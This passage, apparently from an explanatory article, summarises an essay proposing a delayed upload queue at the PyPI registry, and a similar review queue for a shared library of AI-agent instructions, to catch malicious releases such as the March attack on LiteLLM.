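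The free-rider essay argues that an upload queue at the registry would be better. A new release would go to scanners and volunteer testers first and reach the public a few days later, much as Debian, a version of Linux, holds new packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing edition. The registry would also notify every maintainer when a release enters the queue, which might have exposed the March attack on LiteLLM before anyone installed the malware, provided the attackers couldn't silence the notices. The essay also calls for a queue in a shared library of instructions for AI agents, which its author is building. Moderators and the agents' owners would review each upload, since agents may follow harmful instructions they download.

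A queue would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns, but it would also delay releases for everyone, including those who urgently need a fix. The essay suggests reviewing security fixes faster and charging companies that want a faster review for commercial reasons. That would require reviewers at all hours, but PyPI had one full-time safety employee in May 2026.
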